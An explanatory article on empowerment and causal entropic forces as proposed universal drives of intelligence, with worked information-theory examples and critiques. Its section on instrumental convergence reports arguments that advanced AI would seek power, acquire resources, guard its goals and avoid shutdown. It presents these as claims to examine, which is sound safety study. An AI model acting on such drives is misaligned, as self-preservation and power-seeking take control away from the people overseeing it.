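# Empowerment and causal entropic forces as proposed universal drives of intelligence

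## What is being claimed when intelligence is said to keep its options open?

Empowerment and causal entropic forces are two mathematical proposals about what intelligent behaviour has in common across very different creatures and machines. Both start from the idea that an intelligent agent tends to move into situations that leave many different futures open to it. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program. Empowerment came from information theory and the study of adaptive systems, and causal entropic forces came from statistical physics. AI safety researchers have since taken an interest in the idea because a machine that seeks options for itself may end up seeking power over people, but also because one that protects people's options may make a good assistant.

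*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduces the idea with three examples. A bacterium does well with more sugar, a chimpanzee with high status in its group, and a person with money in the bank. These measures of success don't transfer from one case to another, but sugar, status and money all provide more options. Sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places to reproduce, status gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives the person more courses of action. Othello players similarly noticed that, other things being equal, the player with more available moves is better off.

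From this, Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that a single measure of options might serve every species, and that an individual could work it out from its own situation without knowing the whole world. They thought such a measure would be useful because evolution corrects mistakes mainly through death, which gives a small population slow and sparse feedback. An inborn preference for situations with many options could help an animal act sensibly in circumstances its ancestors never met.

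*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the work that followed, gives a more everyday example. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle at hand, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without one. They value being prepared. The example also shows how modest the original idea was, because "better" here means better if everything else is equal, and nobody was proposing that options outweigh all other goods.

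### The two proposals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, published empowerment in 2005, in the paper with the bacterium and in a companion, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Counting an agent's available actions is a poor way to measure its options. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead, as far as it can perceive, to the same result has fewer options than one that can reliably bring about either of two situations and tell them apart. So they treated the route from an agent's actions through the world to its sensors as a communication channel. They defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel, which is the most influence the agent could have on what it later senses, whether or not it uses that influence. The measure depends on the agent's body and surroundings but not on any task. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they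 suggested that empowerment might indicate the direction in which evolution adapts an organism's senses and movements to each other.

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer introduced causal entropic forces in a short paper in *Physical Review Letters* in April 2013. An ordinary entropic force, like the one that pulls a stretched rubber band back, moves a system toward conditions that can come about in many ways. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) describes a force that instead pushes a system toward states from which it could follow the greatest diversity of paths over a fixed stretch of time. In simulations, this force carried a particle to the middle of a box, made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it, and moved discs through two puzzles modelled on animal tests of tool use and cooperation. The paper offers the result as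 a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross was bolder in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), where he spoke of "a grand unified theory of intelligence".

### Bits, channels and policies

Both proposals take their mathematics from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity, entropy, measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

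H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely doors has three. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because one can mostly guess the result.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

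where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Take a wall switch and a lamp in the next room. If somebody sets the switch up or down with equal probability and the lamp always obeys, a look at the lamp removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the switch. If an electrician cuts the wire, the lamp carries no information about the switch at all. But the mutual information is also zero if the wire is sound and nobody ever touches the switch, since then there is no uncertainty to remove.

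Channel capacity separates those last two cases. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Capacity therefore depends on the wiring, not on how anyone uses the switch. A working wire has a capacity of one bit even if nobody touches the switch, and a cut wire has a capacity of zero. A faulty wire that puts the lamp in the wrong state 11% of the time has a capacity of about half a bit. Potential empowerment is this capacity, while effective empowerment is the mutual information that results from the agent's actual behavior. Capacity also has a causal direction, because it assumes that someone can set the input at will, whereas mutual information is the same from switch to lamp as from lamp to switch.

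The remaining terms come from the study of decisions over time and can be illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its state is where it stands, how much charge it has left and which tiles are dirty. Its actions are the things it can do next, such as moving forward or turning. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "head for the charger when the battery falls below a fifth". Its horizon is the number of steps ahead that its plan covers. A low battery matters much more over a thousand steps than over one. A reward is a number that the designer assigns to an outcome, such as one point for each tile cleaned.

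Intrinsic motivation moves an agent to act without external reward, as when a well-fed animal in no pain goes off to explore. Empowerment is one form of intrinsic motivation, but Salge and colleagues point out that it differs from curiosity. A curious agent leaves a place once it has learned to predict what happens there, whereas an agent that maximizes empowerment has no reason to leave a place where it has many options, even if it knows very little about the rest of the world.

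### Four different claims

The statement that intelligence keeps its options open can express at least four claims, about description, design, assistance and universality. Enthusiasts and critics often treat these as one claim, but the four need quite different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The descriptive claim is that organisms behave as if they maximized their options. Salge and colleagues restrict it to organisms that have no specific goal at the moment, and it does not require any nervous system to compute a channel capacity. They also hypothesize that natural selection tends to shape bodies in ways that increase empowerment over the generations. On this view, fish that live in permanent darkness lose their eyes because eyes use energy without giving them any information about the effects of their actions. To support the descriptive claim, a researcher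 would need to predict what an animal or a person will do from a measurement of their options, and do so more accurately than someone who appeals to hunger, habit or curiosity. To test the hypothesis about bodies, Salge and colleagues propose evolving simulated creatures toward some unrelated objective and checking whether their empowerment rises along the way. In 2013 they did not think that anyone had a conclusive argument for either the descriptive claim or the hypothesis about bodies.

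The design claim is that an artificial agent will behave intelligently if its makers give it this drive. Researchers can test this by building the agent and watching what it does. The cart that balances its pole is evidence for the design claim, but it doesn't show why a crow picks up a stick, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. By 2013 researchers had used empowerment to balance poles and to find central places in mazes. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not go to a state that offers few options, even if the designer wants it there. A fair test therefore has to include tasks whose solution is a dead end, as well as tasks like pole balancing, where the desired state happens to be one with many options.

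The claim about assistance is that an AI should maximize people's options rather than its own, and that it can help them this way without guessing what they want. This claim does not depend on whether animals or machines want options for themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming. The assistant, a large language model, learns to fill in the stretches of text that another model can easily predict, and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. Trials with users can show whether such an assistant is helpful, but saying that an AI should work this way also requires a moral argument that more options are good for the person who has them and do not come at the expense of others. Both parts of that argument are open to doubt. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant that serves one person can leave a bystander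 with less influence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity does not account for people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, or how to weigh several people against each other.

The universality claim, by far the boldest, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent will come to want options for their own sake, whatever its makers built it to want. Wissner-Gross came close to this claim in an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. He suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of all possible futures, and he thought it conceivable that an AI that repeatedly improved itself would drift toward maximizing its future possibilities. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make a more formal case in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They study AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical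 ideal of an agent, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They argue that a learning agent that converges on AIXI also maximizes an approximate form of empowerment, and that it would seek power partly from this inner drive and not only to secure reward. Their argument is purely theoretical.

Agents that engineers built to want options cannot support the claim that the drive is universal to intelligence, because they would want options at any level of intelligence. Supporting the claim would require a proof, or a series of agents with other goals in which the desire for options appears as intelligence increases.

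### Options as a means and options as an end

The universality claim depends mostly on the phrase "for their own sake". An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Someone saving up for a house wants the money instrumentally and the life in the house terminally.

Agents with different final goals may still want many of the same means. A machine whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi, for example, still needs electricity and computes fewer digits if someone switches it off. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word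 misleading because it suggests a felt urge, whereas most people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without any drive to do so. He restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges that thesis's inference from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is less critical. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent means, but doubts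 that it predicts much in general, since one often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means, not wisdom or moral insight. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible and does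 not claim that every combination would be easy to build.

Instrumental convergence is compatible with orthogonality, since it concerns means and orthogonality concerns ends, but the universality claim is not. If every sufficiently intelligent agent comes to want options for their own sake, then no highly intelligent agent can care only about digits of pi or grains of sand, because becoming intelligent will have given it another final goal. That would rule out many of the combinations of intelligence and final goals that Bostrom allows.

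Wanting options as a means to a goal and wanting them for their own sake can produce the same behavior for a long time. A chess player who wants only to win will usually keep many moves available, and so will one who values having moves available for its own sake. When checkmate is possible, the first player delivers it, but the second has a reason to delay because checkmate ends the game and every option in it. Similarly, an AI's gathering resources and avoiding shutdown is not evidence against orthogonality, because instrumental convergence already predicts this behavior.

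The universality claim contradicts the orthogonality thesis only if it means that every intelligent agent must value options for their own sake. If the AI systems people actually build usually ended up doing so, that would be important to know, but it would be compatible with the thesis, which is about which minds are possible rather than which are common. Hayashi and Takahashi's argument is of interest here because the other side also uses AIXI. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, presents it as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that can have essentially any goal. If he is right, the empowerment that Hayashi and Takahashi find in AIXI must be a by-product of its pursuit of reward, not an additional goal.

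## How is empowerment defined and calculated?

To test any of these claims, a researcher needs a number for the options an agent has in a particular situation. Klyubin and colleagues get one by calculating the channel capacity from a whole sequence of actions to a later sensor reading. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead, empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;Y | s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, Y is what the agent senses after the last of them, and p(a) is a way of spreading probability over all the possible sequences. Written out, the mutual information is

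I(A;Y | s) = Σ p(a) p(y|a) log₂ [p(y|a) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over every sequence a and every reading y. The situation itself fixes p(y|a), the chance of each reading after each sequence. The other term, p(y), is the chance of that reading averaged over all the sequences. A sequence therefore adds a lot to the total when it leads to readings that other sequences rarely produce. If every sequence leads to the same mix of readings, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the agent's empowerment.

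### Counting states in a world without chance

The formula becomes simpler when nothing is random. Each sequence then leads to exactly one reading, so knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the reading, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading, H(Y). Entropy is greatest when all the possible readings are equally likely, and a suitable choice of weights can always make them so. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart.

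In a simple example, an agent on a grid can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it senses only its own position. From the middle of a large room, it can reach 13 cells in two steps: its own, the four beside it, the four diagonal neighbours and the four two cells away in a straight line. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits. Away from walls, n steps reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. In a corner, where walking into a wall leaves the agent in place, two steps reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

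The weights matter even here. The 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 destinations, because some end in the same cell, as north-then-south and staying put twice do. An agent that picked among the 25 with equal probability would finish where it started one time in five, and its actions would carry only 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70 bits, it has to give more weight to sequences whose destinations few other sequences reach.

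Klyubin and colleagues made the same count in a maze of ten cells by ten. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or between 11 and 46 reachable cells. They also found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so a local calculation gave information about the whole maze. This is less surprising given that the best cells reach about 85 of the 100 cells in ten steps. Salge and colleagues point out that the relation must fail when something very different lies just beyond the horizon, and that nobody had worked out in general when it holds.

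### Actions that sometimes fail

When actions can fail, counting reachable states is not enough to calculate empowerment. Suppose an agent can set a two-way switch to left or right, but the switch goes the wrong way 10% of the time. The agent can reach both positions, so counting them would give an empowerment of one bit. But knowing which way the agent tried to set the switch still leaves some uncertainty about where it ended up. This uncertainty, H(Y|A), is about 0.47 bits.

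The two actions are equally reliable, so the best weights are one half each. The two positions are then equally likely, so H(Y) is one bit and the empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The best weights are harder to guess when one action is more reliable than another. Suppose the agent can push a heavy block, which moves half the time, or wait, in which case the block never moves. Waiting has a certain result and pushing doesn't, so the best distribution should favour waiting, but it isn't obvious by how much. The standard way to find out is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with any weights above zero and improves them in rounds. In each round it gives every action a score:

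d(a) = Σ p(y|a) ln [p(y|a) / p(y)]

The score measures how much the results of that action differ from the average results. The algorithm then multiplies each weight by e raised to the power of its action's score, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The logarithm is natural, to match the exponential.

With equal weights, the block moves a quarter of the time overall. The score for pushing is

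0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) ≈ 0.144

and the score for waiting is ln(1/0.75) ≈ 0.288. The multipliers are therefore about 1.155 and 1.333, and after rescaling the weight on pushing falls from 0.5 to 0.464. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

| Round | Weight on pushing | Weight on waiting | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.536 | 0.317 |
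| 2 | 0.441 | 0.559 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.322 |

At the limit, the two actions have equal scores, so another round would change nothing. The agent's empowerment is about 0.32 bits, well below that of the agent with the unreliable switch, although each has two actions and two possible results.

The algorithm converges to the exact value, but it needs a complete table of what each action sequence does, and that table grows quickly with sequence length. Five actions make 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most, then extends each one from where it ends. For large worlds, researchers train neural networks to approximate the value.

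### From a score to a move

Empowerment gives each state a number, and an agent needs a rule to turn those numbers into behaviour. Usually, the rule is to move to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. With a two-step horizon, an agent in the corner of the large room has 6 reachable cells. It steps along the wall to a cell with 8, then away from the wall to one with 11, then to cells with 12 and 13. Its empowerment has then risen from 2.58 to 3.70 bits. Every other cell at least two steps from the walls has the same empowerment, so moving further would not increase it.

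Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, distinguish the action an agent takes from the action sequences it considers, but never carries out, in order to score a state. The weights that achieve capacity are therefore not the agent's policy. In the example of the block, a weight of 0.4 on pushing doesn't mean that the agent will push 40% of the time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about measuring people's empowerment, where the maximizing distribution is used to score a state and does not describe what the person will do.

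The rule also makes an agent avoid death without a separate instruction. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which gives it zero empowerment. A state from which most action sequences lead to death within the horizon also has low empowerment, because those sequences all have the same outcome.

An agent that looks only at neighbouring states can get stuck, because the path to a much better region may lead through worse states. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore have the agent maximize the total empowerment of all the states it will visit, with later states counting for less. Such an agent can accept a temporary loss of options to gain more later.

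### Choices that change the verdict

The formula leaves several choices open, and researchers who make these choices differently can disagree about which of two situations is better. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) noted that nobody knew how the many related measures were connected to each other.

An agent's empowerment depends partly on what it can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their open grid and calculated empowerment over five steps. An agent that can push the box and perceive its position has up to 7.79 bits near the box, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places. Far from the box it has 5.93 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 61 cells it can reach. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, every cell scores 5.93 bits, even though the agent's actions affect the world in the same way. An agent driven by empowerment would therefore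 go to the pushable box only if it could perceive it. A box too heavy to move obstructs the agent, so cells near it score slightly less whether or not the agent perceives it.

More detailed sensors can make empowerment less useful. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, studied a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese at the end of one arm, an electric shock at the end of the other, and a cue at the foot of the T that shows which arm has the cheese. A standard software version of this maze reports position, reward and cue separately, which makes 24 possible observations. Every action then leads to its own set of observations, so the agent has maximum empowerment before it has learned anything about where the cheese is. Wilson and colleagues had to build a version with fewer observations to get a useful result. Salge and colleagues describe a more extreme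 case, where an agent's sensors record every action it has ever taken. In any state, each action sequence then leads to a different reading, so all states have the same empowerment.

Researchers often deal with this by choosing which variables count. In the survival game Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured the agent's empowerment over the contents of its inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst. Otherwise the agent would have had a reason to learn how to lower its own health, since that too is a form of control. The choice was sensible, but it brought the designers' judgment about what matters into a measure that was supposed to be independent of any task.

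Another choice is whether to count only the agent's final position or its whole path. Suppose one building has four corridors to the same exit, and another has two exits with one corridor to each. Counting only exits gives the first building 0 bits and the second 1 bit. Counting whole paths raises the first to 2 bits and leaves the second at 1, which reverses their ranking. In the large room, counting whole paths raises the two-step score from 3.70 to 4.64 bits in the middle and from 2.58 to 3.46 bits in the corner.

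The original definition also assumes open-loop control, meaning that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without responding to what it observes. Under closed-loop control, later actions can depend on what the agent has observed so far. For example, suppose an agent can set a lamp's switch twice before someone checks whether the lamp is on, and there is an even chance that the switch is wired upside down. Any fixed pair of settings leaves the lamp on half the time, so the agent's open-loop empowerment over the final state is zero. If the agent can look at the lamp after the first turn, it learns how the switch works and can choose whether to leave the lamp on or off, so its closed-loop empowerment is one bit.

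Feedback makes a large difference to empowerment in a 2025 simulation by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, although Salge and colleagues had expected in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios. A robot stands on the near side of a bridge three cells long, with deadly water on both sides and a large open area beyond. Wind sometimes pushes the robot into a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment falls as the robot approaches the middle of the bridge, because many action sequences fixed in advance end in the water, so a robot that always moves to increase it stays on the near side. Empowerment calculated with feedback rises steadily all the way across, because the robot could correct its course after each gust. The two measures are equal when there is no wind, and the gap widens as the wind gets stronger. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani designed the bridge to bring out this difference,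 so the simulation doesn't show how often feedback matters.

Their measure, process empowerment, partly counts events that the agent merely observes, a drawback they acknowledge. This happens because it is the largest possible mutual information between the final reading and the actions and intermediate readings that came before it. Suppose the agent watches a coin land and cannot move it afterwards. The first sight of the coin predicts the second perfectly, so the agent's process empowerment is one bit even though it has no influence on the coin.

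Directed information avoids this. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets out a version due to Capdepuy, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

For the agent watching the coin, every term is zero. But this version scores the whole series of observations, not just the last one, so it also changes the answer to the question about corridors and exits. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani would prefer to measure how the actions affect only the final observation, but they don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for that.

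The horizon matters at least as much. An agent in the middle of a locked three-by-three room has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field, 2.32 bits, because each can reach five cells. Over ten steps, the agent in the room can still reach only 9 cells, or 3.17 bits, while the agent in the field can reach 221, or 7.79 bits. A short horizon can therefore hide how confined an agent is. A very long horizon can also hide differences between positions. If an agent has enough steps to get from any cell of the ten-by-ten maze to any other, every cell has an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any structure in the world.

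In some physical systems, the dynamics suggest a horizon. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, studied linear systems with random disturbances and a limit on the energy available for control. In their example, the effect of each input gradually faded, so only the most recent stretch of control had much effect on the final state, and extending the horizon beyond that stretch added almost nothing. The effects of actions do not fade this way in a maze with a locked door, so the result does not help choose a horizon there.

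The last choice is between potential and effective empowerment. Wilson and colleagues borrow Polani's example of a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal. He could kick it in many directions, so his potential empowerment is high. But he will certainly shoot because he wants to score, so his actions carry hardly any information and his effective empowerment is close to zero. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so it is useful as a lower estimate. However, it is a poor measure of what an agent is able to do, because any agent that is certain to take one particular action scores zero.

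### The password that nobody knows

Potential empowerment avoids the footballer's problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants, but it doesn't depend on what the agent knows either. The maximum runs over every distribution of actions, as if the agent were free to choose any of them. Klyubin and colleagues describe this as an agent with "free will", and Wilson and colleagues call it the free-choice assumption. The assumption makes sense because a measure of options should distinguish a man who happily stays in an unlocked room from one who happily stays in a locked room, even though both behave the same way.

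The assumption causes trouble when the hard part is knowing which action to take. Suppose a safe opens only to one eight-letter password, out of about 209 billion possible strings, and a burglar who doesn't know it gets a single try. He can physically type the right password, so his actions can lead to two distinguishable results, an open safe and a closed one. The calculation assigns half the probability to the correct password and half to the others, which gives him one bit of empowerment, the same as the owner. If he typed at random, his actions would carry less than a billionth of a bit of information. The same reasoning makes a beginner at chess as empowered as a grandmaster in the same position, since both can physically make every winning move.

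One proposed fix is "feasible empowerment", which *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines as the capacity that remains when the calculation includes only action sequences within the agent's initial budget. This improves the measure for a robot with a nearly empty battery, but not for the burglar, because typing the right password takes no more effort than typing a wrong one.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines empowerment relative to a set of possible agents, so the maximum covers only the ways of acting in that set. A researcher could use the set to represent what a certain kind of mind or machine can do. But a program that types the right password is about as simple as one that types any other fixed string. To exclude that program for a burglar who doesn't know the password, the researcher needs a reason based on the burglar's knowledge, which the set alone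 does not provide.

Wilson and colleagues call the capacity objective empowerment when it uses the true probabilities of each result, and subjective empowerment when it uses the probabilities the agent believes in. To the burglar, every string is equally unlikely to open the safe, so he expects the same results from all his actions and his subjective empowerment is zero, while the owner's is 1 bit. In their T-shaped maze, an agent can go left, right or to the cue. Before it sees the cue, it expects the same even chance of cheese or shock from either arm, so left and right count as one action and its subjective empowerment is 1 bit. After it sees the cue, it expects a different result from each of the three actions and has 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm first, it is trapped there and its empowerment is zero.

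Subjective empowerment works well for an agent choosing its own next move, since the agent can rely only on its beliefs, but it is a less reliable measure of what the agent can really do. A burglar who is certain he knows a safe's password, but is wrong, has one bit of subjective empowerment even though he can't open the safe. Wilson and colleagues want to measure "true empowerment", which would account for mistaken beliefs and the agent's goals, but they have no working definition of it. Measuring another person's subjective empowerment also requires finding out what that person believes.

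In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) replace the free choice of actions with a model of how a person pursues goals. Their measure depends on how likely the person would be to achieve each result if that result were the goal, so it is lower for someone who is bad at choosing actions. They argue that channel capacity, in a sense, describes a fully rational actor. Their measure can account for the chess beginner's lack of skill, as long as the model of the beginner's play is accurate. The burglar's score will be right only if the model also includes his ignorance of the password, because even a perfectly rational burglar wouldn't know it.

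## What is a causal entropic force, and do the 2013 results hold up?

Wissner-Gross and Freer came to the idea from physics, by extending a force that anyone can feel in a rubber band. Rubber consists of long, flexible molecules. A molecule whose ends are close together can fold up in a vast number of ways, whereas one at full stretch has only one shape left. Thermal motion keeps rearranging the molecules at random, and since nearly all the possible arrangements are crumpled ones, the band pulls back. Physicists call each detailed arrangement a microstate, and each condition visible from outside, such as the length of the band, a macrostate. The more microstates a macrostate contains, the higher its entropy S. The entropic force is

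F = T ∇S

where T is the temperature and ∇S, the gradient of S, points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest.

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this formula but changed what it counts. Their microstates are whole paths that a system could follow from now until a time τ later. The macrostate is the system's present state, so all the paths that begin there belong together. The causal path entropy of a present state x₀ is

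S_c(x₀, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | x₀) ln Pr(path | x₀) d(path)

The integral runs over every possible path, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which puts the result in physical units. Otherwise this is Shannon's entropy again, applied to the question of which path the system will take. The probability of each path averages over everything the surroundings might do in the meantime. The causal entropic force is then

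F = T_c ∇S_c

T_c, the causal path temperature, is a constant that sets the strength of the force, not the temperature of any object. T_c and the horizon τ are the formula's only free parameters.

The force disappears when the horizon is zero. It also disappears in a world that looks the same from every position, because no place has more paths than any other, and in a fully deterministic world, because each state has a single path and therefore no entropy. But empowerment can be high in a deterministic world, because it counts only variety that the agent controls.

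Such a force does not act on ordinary particles, because they have no access to their possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could estimate the force by simulating many possible futures with a learned model of its world, and then move accordingly.

### A walker in a corridor

A small example shows where the force comes from. A walker in a corridor of five cells takes two random steps. Each step goes left or right with equal probability, except in the end cells, where the walker can only step inward.

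From an end cell, the first step is forced and the second is random, so there are two equally likely paths, or 1 bit of path entropy. From the next cell, the walker goes to the end half the time and must then come back. The other half, it goes to the centre and can then step either way. The three paths have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits. From the centre there are four equally likely paths, or 2 bits. Path entropy rises toward the middle of the corridor, so a causal entropic force would push the walker inward.

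### The four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to four simulated mechanical systems. They needed some randomness, because without it every path entropy would be zero, so they connected the parts that the force acts on to a heat reservoir. At short, regular intervals the reservoir cancels a part's momentum and gives it a fresh random push. The pushes follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and their typical size is the same wherever the system happens to be. From these assumptions they derived a working formula:

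F = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f(0) Pr(path | x₀) ln Pr(path | x₀) d(path)

Here T_r is the temperature of the reservoir and f(0) is the first random push. The force is an average of all the first pushes the system might receive, weighted toward pushes that lead to a greater variety of paths. The variety includes the movements of everything in the system, even objects the force does not act on.

In the simplest simulation, the force drives a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls overall. Diffusion alone would shift only the particle's average position toward the centre, while its most likely position would remain its starting point.

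The second system is a cart with a pole that hangs from a pivot. The force acts only on the cart, yet the cart swings the pole up and keeps it upright. The pole wobbles slightly, which reminded Wissner-Gross and Freer of how people sway when standing. They explain that an upright pole can easily fall to any other angle, so more paths are open to it than to a hanging one. A spinning pole would also pass through every angle, but it would always turn the same way, which limits the variety of its motion.

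They based the other two systems on tests that biologists give to animals. In a puzzle modelled on experiments with chimpanzees and crows, a large disc stands for the animal. One small disc, the potential tool, lies outside a tube too narrow for the large disc, and another is fixed inside the tube. Under the force, the large disc knocks the tool into the tube, where it strikes the second disc and frees it. The large disc can then bump the freed disc around, which Wissner-Gross and Freer describe as a sort of "play".

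The cooperation puzzle is modeled on experiments with chimpanzees, rooks and elephants, in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope together to get an object that is out of reach. Two discs occupy separate compartments, each with a light "handle" disc attached to one end of the same string. The string winds around a bar that carries a target disc. A separate causal entropic force acts on each disc, with no shared control. The discs line up and push down on the handles at the same time, which brings the target into their compartments.

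The letter gives the horizon only relative to each system's speed. Interesting behaviour appeared when the horizon was longer than the system's characteristic time, which for the cart is the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle under gravity. The force also had to be strong enough that k_B T_c exceeded the system's characteristic energy, such as the energy needed to lift the pole.

The modellers therefore made many choices by hand, including the horizon, the strength of the force and the parts it would act on. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose masses and drag so that pulling together would work much better than pulling alone, and they set the two discs at unequal starting positions so that success would require good timing. The force also depends on the true probabilities of the paths, so each disc moves as if it had a perfect model of its world.

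In both puzzles, the outcome that counts as success also increases path entropy, because a disc that comes loose or comes within reach can move in new ways, all of which add to the total. Being able to move any object has this effect, whereas a crow in the original kind of test wants the food. If the simulation had contained a heap of loose discs in another corner, the large disc might well have gone there and left the tube alone. The programmers of the software, called Entropica, fixed its objective, which is to increase path entropy, and the software only works out how to do so, although Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that it "actually self-determines what its own objective is".

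### Kappen's objection

The most serious challenge is mathematical. In a short note titled *Comment*, Hilbert Kappen (2018) argues that Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition gives no force in the systems they simulated.

He begins by cutting each path into steps. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over the places where the system might be by then:

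S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + Σ ∫ q_t(x | x₀) s_t(x) dx

Here s_t(x) is the uncertainty about the next step for a system in state x at time t, q_t(x | x₀) is the probability that it is in that state at that time, and the sum runs over all later steps. In the corridor, the first step of a walker that starts next to an end cell has 1 bit of entropy. The second has 0 or 1 bit with equal probability, an average of 0.5, so the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits, as before.

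Kappen then calculates the entropy of a single step. In the simulated systems, the next state is a predictable change plus Gaussian noise. Gravity, springs and the system's present speed all affect the predictable part, which moves the centre of the bell curve. Its entropy, however, depends only on its width:

s_t(x) = ½ log det ν(t, x) + constant

where ν is the covariance matrix of the noise, a table of how strong the noise is in each direction, and det ν is its determinant. When noise acts on only some of the variables, as with the cart and its pole, a similar formula covers just those.

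If the noise has the same strength everywhere, every state has the same one-step entropy. The total path entropy is then the same for every starting state, so its gradient and the resulting force are both zero. A hanging pole has exactly the same path entropy as an upright one, so no entropic force drives the cart to swing the pole up.

A small change to the corridor has the same effect. Suppose a walker that steps into a wall stays in its cell. Each step then has two equally likely results in every cell, including the end cells. Every starting cell has four equally likely paths and scores 2 bits, so nothing pushes the walker inward. In the earlier version, the push arose only because the walls made some steps less random than others.

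Wissner-Gross and Freer's working formula leads to the same conclusion. With uniform noise, the logarithm of a path's probability depends only on the squares of the random pushes, so a first push to the left has the same weight as an equal push to the right, and the two cancel.

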